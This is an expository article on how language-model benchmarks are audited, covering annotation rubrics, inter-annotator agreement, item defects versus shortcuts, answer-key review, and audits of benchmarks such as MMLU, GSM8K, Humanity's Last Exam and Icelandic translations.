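# Annotation rubrics and inter-annotator agreement in language-model benchmarks: what they catch and what they miss

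## Benchmark items, annotators and the two meanings of "artifact"

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. Researchers run a model on the set and publish the share it gets right as its score. People use these scores to compare models, track progress and decide whether a model is good enough for a given job. These uses depend on the questions making sense and the listed answers being right, but a benchmark usually contains some faults. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts re-read 5,700 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of the full test was faulty. To catch such faults, benchmark designers write criteria for a good question, ask several people to apply them separately, and measure how much those people agree.

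### The parts of an item

A benchmark item consists of a question, a reference answer (or answer key) and a grader, the procedure that compares a model's response with the reference answer. In an invented example, the question is "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 15:45. How many minutes does the journey take?" and the reference answer is 95. The simplest grader compares strings of characters, so "95" earns a point and any other response earns nothing. A model that earns 180 points on 200 such items scores 90%.

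Other graders run a model's code against tests or have a second language model judge the response. Exact matching is still the most common method. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 81.3% used it for at least part of the scoring.

The train question is easy and its key is right, but a strict string match can still give zero to a model that correctly responds "95 minutes". Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab describe a similar case in which a correct answer of four dollars, written with cents, fails because the grader accepts only "4". They also inspected the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as graded by a public leaderboard. About 30 were invalid, 93% of them because of the grading. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*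 that such faults take more work to find, because a reviewer has to read what models wrote as well as the question and its key.

### Annotators, rubrics and adjudication

An annotator is a person who judges items. The annotation rubric gives annotators criteria and a rating scale, so that they all look for the same things. For the train item, they might check whether the question has only one sensible reading and whether 95 is correct, then rate the item "sound", "doubtful" or "faulty". Most annotators would rate the item sound, but one might notice that trains can cross time-zone borders and rate it doubtful.

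That second opinion is useful only if the annotator formed it alone. In independent labeling, two or more people rate the same item without seeing each other's ratings. Adjudication then settles their disagreements, through discussion or a further reviewer. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used both steps to check 1,934 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. At least two experts reviewed each photograph. The experts agreed on 77% of the photographs, and the whole group then reviewed the other 23% together until it reached a decision on each.

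Adjudication can leave items unresolved. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) put Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields, through outside expert review and then in-house adjudication. They kept 668 items unchanged, repaired 1,143, and released the remaining 689, more than a quarter of the exam, with the label "uncertain".

### Item defects and shortcuts

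The word "artifact" causes trouble in this literature because researchers use it for two problems that have little in common.

One meaning of "artifact" is an item defect, a fault in a single item. Suppose a benchmark asks "Which planet in the solar system has rings?" and its key is "Saturn". Jupiter, Uranus and Neptune also have rings, so a model that answers "Uranus" is right but loses the point. Real defects can be more obvious. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found an arithmetic problem that begins with 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the key was 2. A careful annotator can find this mistake by reading that item alone.

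The other is the shortcut, a pattern across items that lets a model find the expected answer without doing the task. For example, someone writing 200 geography questions with four options each might worry that the right option will be disputed and pad it with qualifications ("the Nile, by most measurements"), making it the longest option in 150 of the questions. A program that ignores the question and always picks the longest option would then score 75%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Every question is clear and every key is correct, so an annotator reviewing the items one at a time would approve them all.

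"Artifact" first referred to shortcuts. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used it for patterns that crowd workers leave when they write sentences on request, and noted that artifacts "do not render any particular example incorrect". *Data Excellence for AI* (2021) repeats a similar definition: a bias in which annotations capture workers' idiosyncrasies that have nothing to do with the task. More recent papers often use the word for defects. Zhai and colleagues use "annotation artifacts" for ambiguous statements and wrong answers, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists "construction and verification artifacts" as the most common source of mislabeled items. "Item defect" and "shortcut" are less ambiguous terms.

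### How defects move a score

Let r be the share of defective items in a benchmark, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and m the rate at which its responses happen to match the faulty keys. The score is then a weighted average:

measured score = (1 − r) × a + r × m

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's items are defective, and a model answers 90% of the sound items correctly but never matches a faulty key. Its score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81, which is nine points below its accuracy on sound items because of the benchmark's defects.

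Comparisons would survive only if faulty keys lowered every model's score by about the same amount. A second model might be right on only 85% of the sound items but match 60% of the faulty keys. It would score 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.825, putting the weaker model ahead by 1.5 points. In general, the weaker model overtakes when its advantage in matching faulty keys exceeds (1 − r)/r times its deficit in accuracy on sound items, where r is the share of defective items. With 10% of items defective, that factor is nine, so overcoming a five-point deficit takes an advantage of more than 45 points. With half the items defective, the factor is one. A lightly flawed benchmark should therefore give inaccurate scores but rank models mostly correctly, while a badly flawed one should get both wrong.

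The evidence fits this fairly well. When Zhai and colleagues tested seven models on Humanity's Last Exam before and after the repairs, full-set scores rose by roughly 8 to 11 points and the models stayed in the same order, except that one tie broke. The formula also recovers the share of repaired items in their test. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on those items and just under 10 points overall, which implies that they made up 26% of the set, and the results for four other models imply the same share. Before the repairs, the models had scored between 8% and 20% on these items. That is only a rough stand-in for m, since some of the items had a badly worded question but a correct key.

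MMLU's virology questions are at the other extreme. Gema and colleagues found faults in 57% of the 100 they sampled, and when they counted only the sound questions, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first. Those ranks exaggerate the change, because 16th was its place on a long public leaderboard and first is its place among ten models, where it had previously been eighth. It also ties for first with three others, and only one question out of 43 separates them from fifth place. The order did change, but a test this small is weak evidence of which of the ten models knows more virology.

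A model may match a wrong answer key on a multiple-choice test by guessing, or because it met the question and its faulty key during training. Gema and colleagues tentatively use the second explanation to account for why some models did as well or better on the faulty items in law and formal logic. A model may also have learned the labelers' habits. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers and found that correcting the labels barely affected the ranking on the full test. On the mislabeled photographs alone, correcting the labels largely reversed the ranking, because the larger networks had learned the systematic errors. NASNet, a large network, dropped from first to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 climbed from last to first.

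How often this happens varies widely. On one set of relabeled images in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), the best of 103 models gained 26% of the items it had previously got wrong but lost 13% of those it had got right, so its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested language models on choosing the dictionary sense of a word. Of the 211 items whose labels had changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 and lost 5, so it had rarely matched the old mistakes.

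Defects in benchmark items can lower or raise a score. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) examines theorem-proving benchmarks written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Two models solved none of 20 theorems whose flawed statements made them unprovable; after correction, one solved three and the other solved two. When the Lean translation is weaker than the intended theorem, the proof gets easier, and models can succeed more often than they would on the intended theorem. If a benchmark contains both faults, its total score may look reasonable because the errors partly cancel.

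Grader faults complicate the formula because they make r differ from model to model. A strict string match, for example, hurts only the models that phrase their answers in a way it doesn't accept. This may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1, as Truong and colleagues report, ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards.

The formula leaves out shortcuts because the items that contain them are sound. Their effect on rankings can be small. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and then dropped the items with two or more writing errors, such as unclear wording or implausible wrong options. Some models moved by up to two places, more than they did after random deletions. Dropping the items with detected shortcuts did not change any model's rank. Shortcuts could still inflate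 scores, because if all ten models relied on a cue equally, every score would overstate what the models can do without changing their order.

### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is how consistently a judgment or measurement repeats. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* illustrates it with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The thermometer is reliable because its readings are consistent, even though they are wrong.

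Construct validity is whether a score measures the ability people say it measures. The "construct" is the ability itself, such as mathematical reasoning. It can't be measured directly the way height can, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, so researchers have to pick a stand-in. For GSM8K, Bean and colleagues break the choice into three parts: the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. The score could mislead because word problems are a narrow sample of reasoning, or because exact match rejects good answers. Only 53.4% of the papers in their review offered any evidence of construct validity.

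Validity requires reliability, because a measurement that changes at random from one run to the next cannot be valid. But a reliable measurement can still be invalid. The program that picks the longest option in the geography test will score 75% every time without using any knowledge of rivers. Similarly, if five annotators all believe that Saturn is the only planet with rings, they will all approve the faulty item, and any agreement statistic will be perfect.

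(The word has a second use. Vendrow and colleagues call a model reliable if it answers simple, clear questions without error, which is a property of the model and not of the measurement.)

These distinctions matter because developers act on benchmark scores. Northcutt and colleagues observe that practitioners have traditionally used test accuracy to choose which model to deploy. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) remark in *Benchmark²* that benchmarks guide deployment and that their users often treat them as ground truth. Developers also rely on benchmarks to find safety problems before release. Bean and colleagues see an added difficulty there, because researchers often dispute what a target such as "harmlessness" means.

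Defects do particular damage near the top of the scale, where a decision may depend on the last few errors. Leading models in early 2025 scored about 95% on GSM8K, and Vendrow and colleagues put its share of faulty questions at 5%. That score could come from a perfect model that matched none of the faulty answer keys, or from a model that matched all of them and failed one sound question in 19. The difference would hardly matter in a film recommender, but it would in a system that checks drug doses. After cleaning samples from 15 benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues found that label noise accounted for more than half of the failures on most of the benchmarks, but that the rest were real errors. For example, when asked which of two events came second, several leading models named the first more than 85% of the time. Developers had tended to assume that the remaining errors on such benchmarks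 were noise, and to retire the benchmarks for that reason.

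## Criteria for a valid and answerable question

A question is valid if it is clear, consistent and specific enough to settle what would count as an answer. It is answerable if test-takers can find that answer with the information and knowledge the designer expects them to have. Validity depends only on the wording, while answerability also depends on what comes with the question, which may be a passage, a search engine or nothing.

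A clear question can be unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. Nobody can work out the dose without knowing the dog's weight.

The opposite problem, a vague question, is harder to notice because models may still answer it readily. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and removed the name or phrase that identified the subject of each. A question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the stripped questions and answered the rest. Only about 6% of those answers mentioned that something was missing or stated what the model had assumed. Yet 48% of the answers matched the answer key, partly because some stripped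 questions still contained strong clues. A designer therefore can't assume a question is sound because models answer it, or even because their answers match the key, so somebody has to judge the wording.

### What annotators check

Six checks cover most criteria for a good question. Several of the failing examples below come from two 2026 studies of unclear benchmark questions, *Who is the richest club in the championship?* by Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, and *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*. The leopard example is from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the wage and letter questions are invented.

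| Check | A question that fails it | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading | When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs? | The Giants could be a football team or a baseball team |
| Stated assumptions | Which smartwatches are the best? | There is no standard for "best" |
| Time and place | What is the minimum wage? | The answer varies by country and year |
| No false premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | Leopards have no wings |
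| No unintended outside knowledge | How old was the author when she wrote this letter? | The letter gives its date but not her year of birth |
| Answer format | How big can this plant become? | The answer could be a height or a diameter |

Designers easily overlook the last check because a person would accept either a height or a diameter, but a strict grader accepts only the measurement in the answer key.

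Unclear questions seem to be common, though estimates of how common are rough. Huang and colleagues used a language model to flag underspecified questions in samples from four benchmarks. It flagged 16% of TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 53% of FRAMES, whose questions chain several facts together. But the model was right on only 77% of 150 questions an expert checked. They also gave it questions from HotpotQA, another of the four, without their original passages, and some of those questions may be clear with the passages.

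The other study audited two benchmarks of questions about photographs. It found that 59% of the questions in E-VQA and 47% of those in InfoSeek left out a needed attribute, time or place. For example, "When is the mating period?" doesn't indicate whether the answer should be a season or a month. The software that generated the questions from templates caused much of the problem by dropping necessary qualifiers.

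### A single label for every criterion

*YourBench* (2025) presents software that uses language models to write test questions from any collection of documents. To find out how many of the questions were usable, its developers sampled 2,000 of them, written by a range of models about documents from after March 1, 2025. Three randomly assigned annotators, from a pool of 20, judged each question with the source text in front of them. They applied three criteria:

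- Clarity: the question is grammatical and unambiguous.
- Contextual answerability: the supplied text is enough to answer it definitively, without outside knowledge or unwarranted assumptions.
- Sensibility: the question is reasonable and coherent in the context of the document.

An annotator could mark a question "valid" only if it met every criterion, and any ambiguity made it "invalid". Each question's final label was the one chosen by the majority of annotators. On average, about 85% of a model's questions were valid, and the best model, o3-mini, reached 96%.

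The annotators' agreement was 0.71 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. With about 85% of questions passing, this implies that any two annotators gave the same label on close to 80% of the questions, and that the three annotators split two to one on roughly 30%. Because a question needs only a majority to pass, some of those that passed probably have ambiguities that one of the three annotators noticed.

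An all-or-nothing label also doesn't show why a question failed. The main text of *YourBench* includes a fourth criterion, that the passages cited with the answer support it, and the citations were at fault in all three published examples of invalid questions. One asks how many children a woman in a news story had. The question is clear and the answer, four, is correct, but the model cited the wrong sentence. So the 15% failure rate is not an estimate of how many questions were badly worded. The rate also grows with the number of criteria. If questions met each of four criteria 96% of the time, independently, only 85% would meet all four (0.96⁴ ≈ 0.85).

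### Three grades and two rounds of review

Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy LLMs?*, graded questions instead of simply passing or failing them. Their benchmark, PubHealthBench, has 8,090 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from UK government guidance on public health. Each question has one correct option and six wrong ones. Reviewers at the UK Health Security Agency sorted a random sample of 800 questions into three grades:

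- Good: the question is answerable, the correct option is clearly the best, and at least some of the wrong options are plausible.
- Acceptable: the question may lack some context or use an uncommon acronym, or the correct option may be imperfect, but it is still the best one on offer.
- Invalid: the question is unanswerable, or the supposedly correct option is wrong or clearly worse than another.

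Pairs of reviewers first graded 150 questions, then the whole group discussed every difference and agreed on a final grade. This showed where reviewers were applying the protocol differently. Reviewers who had taken part then graded the other 650 questions alone. This saved a lot of labor, but it meant that about four-fifths of the grades each depended on one person's judgment. Counting both "good" and "acceptable" questions as valid, the reviewers estimated that 5.5% of the benchmark was invalid, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1% to 7.3%.

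Harris and colleagues call these judgments subjective for two reasons. First, there is no rule for how much context a question needs, so reviewers have to decide. A question about how long to stay home with an infection should name the disease, and perhaps also the age group, the country and the date of the guidance. Second, a good wrong option is nearly right, and reviewers can disagree about when it is as good as the official answer. Most of the invalid questions had this second problem. Models still chose the official answer on 60% of the invalid questions, on average, since it was usually still one of the two best options.

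In a separate exercise, two experts sorted 150 questions from an early, more error-prone version of the benchmark into five categories, such as "ambiguous question" and "multiple correct answers". They agreed on 81% of the questions, but Cohen's kappa, another statistic that discounts chance agreement, was only 0.39. Harris and colleagues report that even experts found it hard to decide how much ambiguity a valid question could have.

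The failure rates of 15% for YourBench and 5.5% for PubHealthBench therefore don't show which has the better questions. YourBench's annotators had to reject any ambiguity, while PubHealthBench's reviewers could call a slightly ambiguous question acceptable. (Other schemes divide the judgment further: HLE-Verified defines validity separately for each component of an item, and reviewers of coding tasks have used a four-level severity scale.)

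Harris and colleagues also put some of the missing context in the prompt instead of in the items. The multiple-choice prompt states that each question concerns UK Health Security Agency guidance available on the government's website as of January 8, 2025. The questions become vaguer than the reviewers had in mind when someone reuses them without that statement.

This matters for the second version of the test, in which models answered the reviewed questions in their own words. The prompt for that version names the agency but leaves out the date and the answer options. A question may be acceptable only because its options show what kind of answer is expected, so a grade given to a question with its options doesn't apply to the version without them. No model scored above 75% on that version, although the best had scored over 90% with options. Harris and colleagues attribute the drop to the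 loss of hints from the options and to models omitting, contradicting or adding to the guidance. Unclear questions could also explain some of the drop.

### Defects from translation and machine generation

Translation can make a clear English question unclear. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) audited 12 benchmarks used to test language models in Icelandic. Some were machine translations of English benchmarks, and a language model had written others from Wikipedia articles. Three of the paper's authors, who have backgrounds in Icelandic linguistics, each labeled the same 1,736 sampled items. They marked an item "IC" if it was incorrect, severely flawed or clearly machine-translated; "F" if it had lesser errors of spelling, grammar or vocabulary; and "OK" if it was valid.

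They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle three annotators and labels that have an order. It ranged from 0.22 to 0.74 across the 12 benchmarks. These six show the range of results:

| Benchmark | Origin of the Icelandic version | Result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-IS | Human translation, adapted to Iceland | No severely flawed items | 0.54 |
| ARC, Miðeind's version | Machine translation with Icelandic names | 55% OK, 7% severely flawed | 0.61 |
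| ARC, EuroEval's version | Machine translation | 20% OK, 37% severely flawed | 0.39 |
| MultiWikiQA-IS | Written by a language model | Less than half OK | 0.71 |
| MMLU-IS | Machine translation | Less than 10% OK | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag-IS | Machine translation | No item OK | 0.22 |

HellaSwag has the lowest agreement in the table, even though the verdict on it is the clearest. No annotator marked any of its items as valid, and they disagreed only over whether each one was flawed or severely flawed. The figure for MMLU is less certain, because the sample had only 28 items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both versions of ARC, a set of American school science questions, so the choice of model can't by itself explain why one version is so much worse.

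Many of the defective questions fail a check in the first table. In Miðeind's version of ARC, the translation replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones and turned Louis Pasteur into "Louis Guðmundsson". The question now credits an invented man with a process that reduces bacteria in milk. A model can probably still explain why the process is useful, but the premise is false. In MultiWikiQA, a question about an article on the philosopher Salvör Nordal asks which couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal. No Sigurjón appears in the article, and the official answer is Salvör's parents. One ARC question in EuroEval's published data consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times.

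A question can pass all six checks and still have other problems. One translated ARC question asks why Nevada gets so little rain. It is clear and has an answer, but Ingimundarson and colleagues doubt that it is sensible to ask in a test for Icelandic. Their objection concerns construct validity, and an annotator who looks only for faulty wording would miss it.

Checking fluency is also not enough. The developer of MultiWikiQA had earlier asked crowd workers to rate the fluency of 150 Icelandic questions, ignoring whether they were answerable, and the average rating was 2.68 out of 3. In the audit, which considered whether the question and answer fit the article, less than half of the sample was valid.

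Human involvement helped but did not guarantee valid questions. Belebele, a reading test, reports using only expert human translators. But in one question in the Icelandic version, the correct answer, the country Turkey, was translated as *kalkúnn*, the bird, even though all the other options are places. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used software.

The annotators knew which benchmarks were machine-made, which may have made them harsher. Their labels also combine factual errors with bad language, although a model may still answer a badly worded question correctly. The audit is good evidence that unchecked translation produces many poor items, but it didn't measure how much these items change scores or rankings.

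### Questions with no answer on purpose

Some benchmarks include unanswerable questions to test whether a model will recognize that it can't answer. According to *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025), SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test from 2018, added 50,000 questions that the passage seems to answer but doesn't. The reference answer for these questions is "cannot be answered". An annotator who applied the usual criteria would reject them all, so the rubric has to record why each question has no answer.

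The reason a question is unanswerable determines what the annotator should check. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) compares several datasets that contain unanswerable questions. Some questions in KUQ ask about unsolved problems or future events, so an annotator has to know whether anyone has found the answer. For SQuAD 2.0, the annotator only needs to read the passage. MuSiQue requires the test-taker to combine facts from several documents, and its designers make a question unanswerable by removing one of them. The annotator then has to make sure that the remaining documents don't supply the missing fact.

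The right response to an unanswerable question also depends on why it can't be answered. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets and sorted their unanswerable questions into six groups: the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the model's information may be out of date, the question is subjective, the context lacks a detail, or the user's intent is unclear. A model can ask for a missing detail or cover several possibilities. It can correct a false premise and answer the corrected question. If its information may be out of date, an approximate answer with a warning is acceptable.

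The benchmark's grader is a language model that gives only a yes-or-no judgment of whether the response abstained from a direct answer. Its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. But its instructions count a refusal to discuss winged leopards as a success, even though the tested model may not have noticed anything wrong with them. A stricter grader could use the recorded reason to check whether the tested model had identified the problem.

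"Unanswerable" labels are often wrong. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) found suspicious labels on 17.2% of the KUQ questions in AbstentionBench. Some open-ended questions were labeled "unknown" in KUQ and so were treated in AbstentionBench as questions a model should not answer, although a thoughtful analysis would be a good response. The same paper found that some SQuAD 2.0 questions were still answerable after being rewritten to be unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues left out a modified version of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, because many of its "unanswerable" queries had answers that didn't depend on the passage, so removing the passage did not make them unanswerable for someone who already knew the answer.

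Raters need to apply the reason too. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the rubric classed a bare request for clarification as an abstention, but the two raters often marked such requests wrong, even though asking may be the best response to a vague question. Their kappa for correctness was still 0.853 because they made the same mistake. The responses they both scored included 19 of these requests, and both raters marked all 19 wrong. Sadi and colleagues found the problem by comparing the labels with the rubric, and they changed 247 labels.

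### Rewriting a question until it passes

Natural Questions includes the query "Who is the richest club in the championship?" Its reference answer is Manchester City. GPT-4o answered Leicester City and got no credit.

The query fails three of the six checks. "The championship" could be any league, and in English football the Championship is the second division, where Manchester City was not playing when the dataset came out in 2019. "Richest" could refer to revenue, profit or the value of a club's assets. The query also gives no date. It passes the other three checks because every league has a richest club, general knowledge is allowed, and the answer is clearly the name of a club.

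Huang and colleagues had language models rewrite such questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed this one to ask which Premier League club had generated the highest revenue according to the most recent financial reports, and GPT-4o then answered Manchester City. The rewrite specifies the league and the meaning of "richest", but "most recent" will refer to different reports next year. This version would pass: "Which football club in the English Premier League reported the highest revenue for the 2022–23 season? Give the club's name." An annotator could still ask whether revenue includes money from selling players, but that matters only if the two definitions would put different clubs on top. A workable rule is to stop adding detail once every reasonable reading leads to the same answer.

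Instead of rewriting the question, someone could have kept "the Championship" as the second division and replaced the reference answer, in which case GPT-4o's original answer might have been right. But Gemini's instructions were to produce a question that fit the existing answer. In another case, the query asked for the code name of a landing barge that served hot meals, and the reference answer was Operation Neptune, the naval part of the Normandy landings. That answer looks wrong because it names an operation rather than a barge. The rewritten question asks for the name of the naval operation and only mentions the hot meals. Rewriting a question with the answer in view can thus hide a wrong answer by changing the question to fit it. Reviewers can avoid this by deciding what a question means before they look at the reference answer.

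Removing the ambiguity also changes which ability the question tests. The original query about the richest club tests whether a model can guess what a careless user meant or recognize that it needs to request clarification. The final version tests whether it can recall one financial fact. People disagree about whether designers should remove ambiguity at all, and either ability could be worth measuring, but a score on one version does not measure the ability tested by the other.

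Rewriting a question to remove ambiguity can also make it easier. One FRAMES question asks who was King of Siam during the sixth-deadliest single-day terrorist attack in US history, which is ambiguous because rankings of attacks differ. The rewritten version names the attack, the Bath School bombing, and gives its date, May 18, 1927, so a model only has to know who was king in 1927.

For this reason, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the gains they report are an upper limit on the harm done by unclear wording. Rewriting the flagged FRAMES questions raised GPT-4o's score, measured by word overlap with the reference answer, from 24.4% to 41.6%, but partly by removing steps that FRAMES was designed to test. A better rewrite of the Siam question would specify which ranking to use and leave the model to find the attack, the date and the king.

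## Criteria for a correct reference answer

Once the meaning of a question is settled, annotators have to check that the reference answer is correct, complete and unique for the question as worded. The answer "3" meets all three criteria for "What positive number has a square of 9?" For "Which real numbers have a square of 9?" it is incomplete because it omits −3. For "Name a number whose square is 9" it is complete but not unique, so a model that correctly answers "−3" would be marked wrong.

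They also need to know which other forms of the answer the grader will accept, since a model could reasonably respond "three" or "x = 3". Humanity's Last Exam uses a language model, o3-mini, as its grader and lets it treat a fraction and the matching decimal as the same answer. (In coding benchmarks, unit tests take the place of the key, and annotators have to ask the same things about the tests.)

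### Solving the question or reviewing the key

An annotator can check a reference answer in two ways. One is to solve the question without seeing the reference answer, then compare the two. The other is to read the reference answer, usually along with the question writer's explanation, and decide whether it is right.

Blind solving is good at finding wrong keys because the key can't influence the solver, but it also produces false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and a blind solver gets 90% of questions right. The solver will disagree with nearly all of the wrong keys, since two independent mistakes rarely coincide, but also with 95 of the 950 correct ones. Someone then has to adjudicate about 145 disputes to find the 50 errors.

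Reviewing the key takes less work than solving the problem independently, but it makes annotators more likely to follow the key. They start with a candidate answer and look for a route to it, and a single bad step in a fluent explanation is easy to miss. An annotator who is unsure has good reason to defer, because the question's writer probably knows the subject better. Rejecting the key also takes more effort, since it requires a counterargument rather than one click. Afterwards, nobody can tell whether an annotator who approved the key worked through the problem or trusted the key. If two annotators both defer to the key, they will agree with each other, and any agreement statistic will count their deference as reliability.

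Blind solving, where annotators answer without seeing the key, is poor at testing whether an answer is unique. Someone who gets "3" and finds that the key is "3" has no reason to look for −3. An annotator who can see the key can ask what else would fit. The natural compromise is to have annotators record their own answer first, then show them the key and ask about alternatives.

Expert review doesn't always settle whether a reference answer is correct. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 Vision on Brazil's National Undergraduate Computer Science Exam* (2024) describes ten multiple-choice questions on which the model's answers differed from the official key. After a second look, six still differed. A panel of three experts unanimously backed the key on three of those six and could not agree on the other three.

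### SATA-Bench's reviewers and the answers they saw

*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used a procedure that falls between blind solving and key review. Its 1,604 "select all that apply" questions cover subjects such as news, law and biomedicine. Under its strictest measure, a model gets credit only if it picks every correct option and no others.

Completeness is hard to guarantee in this format. For several source datasets, Xu and colleagues used the documents' existing topic labels as the correct options and drew wrong options at random from the remaining labels. If the original labelers tagged an article about a wheat tender "wheat" but forgot "grain", "grain" could appear as a wrong option. Even if a key classified each option correctly 98% of the time, independently, only 74% of questions with 15 options would have an entirely correct key (0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74).

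Xu and colleagues found in an early inspection that some questions had no clearly correct answer, so they hired three experienced annotators, at $35 an hour or more, to review 1,650 questions. At least two annotators judged each question, using the original key and four anonymous answers from models in the Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini families. They were told that any of these answers could be wrong. They were to spend at least five minutes on each question and try to solve it before looking at the answers. When two annotators disagreed, the third saw the same material and both decisions, then either settled the label or discarded the question.

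Asking annotators to solve each question first was sensible, but it relied on self-discipline because the answers were part of the same task. Showing five candidates probably made annotators less likely to defer to the key, since disagreement among the candidates would warn them that something was wrong. But when four models agreed on a different answer, annotators would have been inclined to side with the models. That matters because Xu and colleagues later ranked models from the same four families, and each family had a model in the top eight of 27, though strong models would be expected to do well anyway. The annotators also can't have simply copied any one model's answers throughout, because even the best model exactly matched the final key on only 41.8% of questions.

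Xu and colleagues report no agreement rate for the review, and their numbers don't quite add up. Removing the 47 questions discarded for ambiguity or disagreement and another 46 with quality problems would leave 1,557, not 1,604. A designer could measure how much annotators defer to the answer key they are shown by planting wrong keys in some questions with known answers and counting how many they approve.

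### How Humanity's Last Exam reviewed its questions

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organized Humanity's Last Exam and wanted questions that leading models couldn't answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the process. Contributors had to submit a detailed solution with each question and answer. Questions had to be precise, unambiguous and hard to look up, with short answers that experts in the field would accept. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each, the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

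Each question was first tested on several leading models and moved on only if they failed. On multiple-choice questions, they had to do worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then reviewed each of these one to three times, mainly to help its writer improve it. In a second round, organizers and reviewers chose the final questions from the better ones. They published 2,500 and kept a separate set private.

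Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) graded questions against a rubric, but they weren't expected to verify a solution in full if doing so would take more than five minutes. Solving a question hard enough for this exam would often take much longer, so many answer keys must have received a quick reading at most.

The difficulty filter made this riskier, because models are likely to fail a question whose key is wrong. Suppose 4% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and the models never matched any of them. All 2,800 would have passed the filter and made up more than a fifth of the 13,000 survivors. The true starting rate is unknown, and some attempts were probably new versions of an earlier question, but the filter would concentrate errors whatever the rate. The reviewers therefore received a much higher share of wrong keys than the contributors had written,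 and had little time to check them.

Phan and colleagues also had students solve samples of the questions in full, a far stronger test than a five-minute reading. After the release, Scale AI offered a bounty for reports of major errors, excluding typos. Such reports help correct the benchmark, but they can't establish its error rate because nobody knows how many questions the participants examined.

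### FutureHouse's audit and the organizers' estimate

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, became suspicious of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam when it tested its agents on them. In July 2025 it announced that published evidence directly conflicted with the answers to about 29% of the text-only questions in those subjects. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the estimate came from human review and AI-backed analysis, and that FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions. FutureHouse blamed the difficulty filter for encouraging trick questions that confused their own writers and reviewers.

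FutureHouse's objections differ in how seriously they undermine the answer key. One question is about which noble gas was rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the key is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever been made, that theory predicts it is a solid, and that published tables of terrestrial noble gases leave it out. Much of that dispute is about what the question means. Another key gives one hour as the time limit for using a single-dose ampule after opening it in a sterile environment. That key is wrong if, as FutureHouse and an independent expert read the relevant US standard, the one-hour limit applies to vials and ampules are for immediate use only.

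The third example is less clear. According to the key, adult snakeflies have been recorded feeding on nectar, and the writer's explanation mentions several papers. FutureHouse couldn't find any such papers, and the studies it did find reported other foods. The records may exist but be hard to find, so the failed search is a good reason to doubt the key but doesn't show that it is false. The 29% is therefore best read as the share of keys that are in serious doubt.

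Phan and colleagues revised their paper in response. The expert disagreement rate had been 15.4% across the whole exam, based on two audits of 200 questions, and was about 18% in a new review of biology, chemistry and health questions. They add that the rate for that subset would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's.

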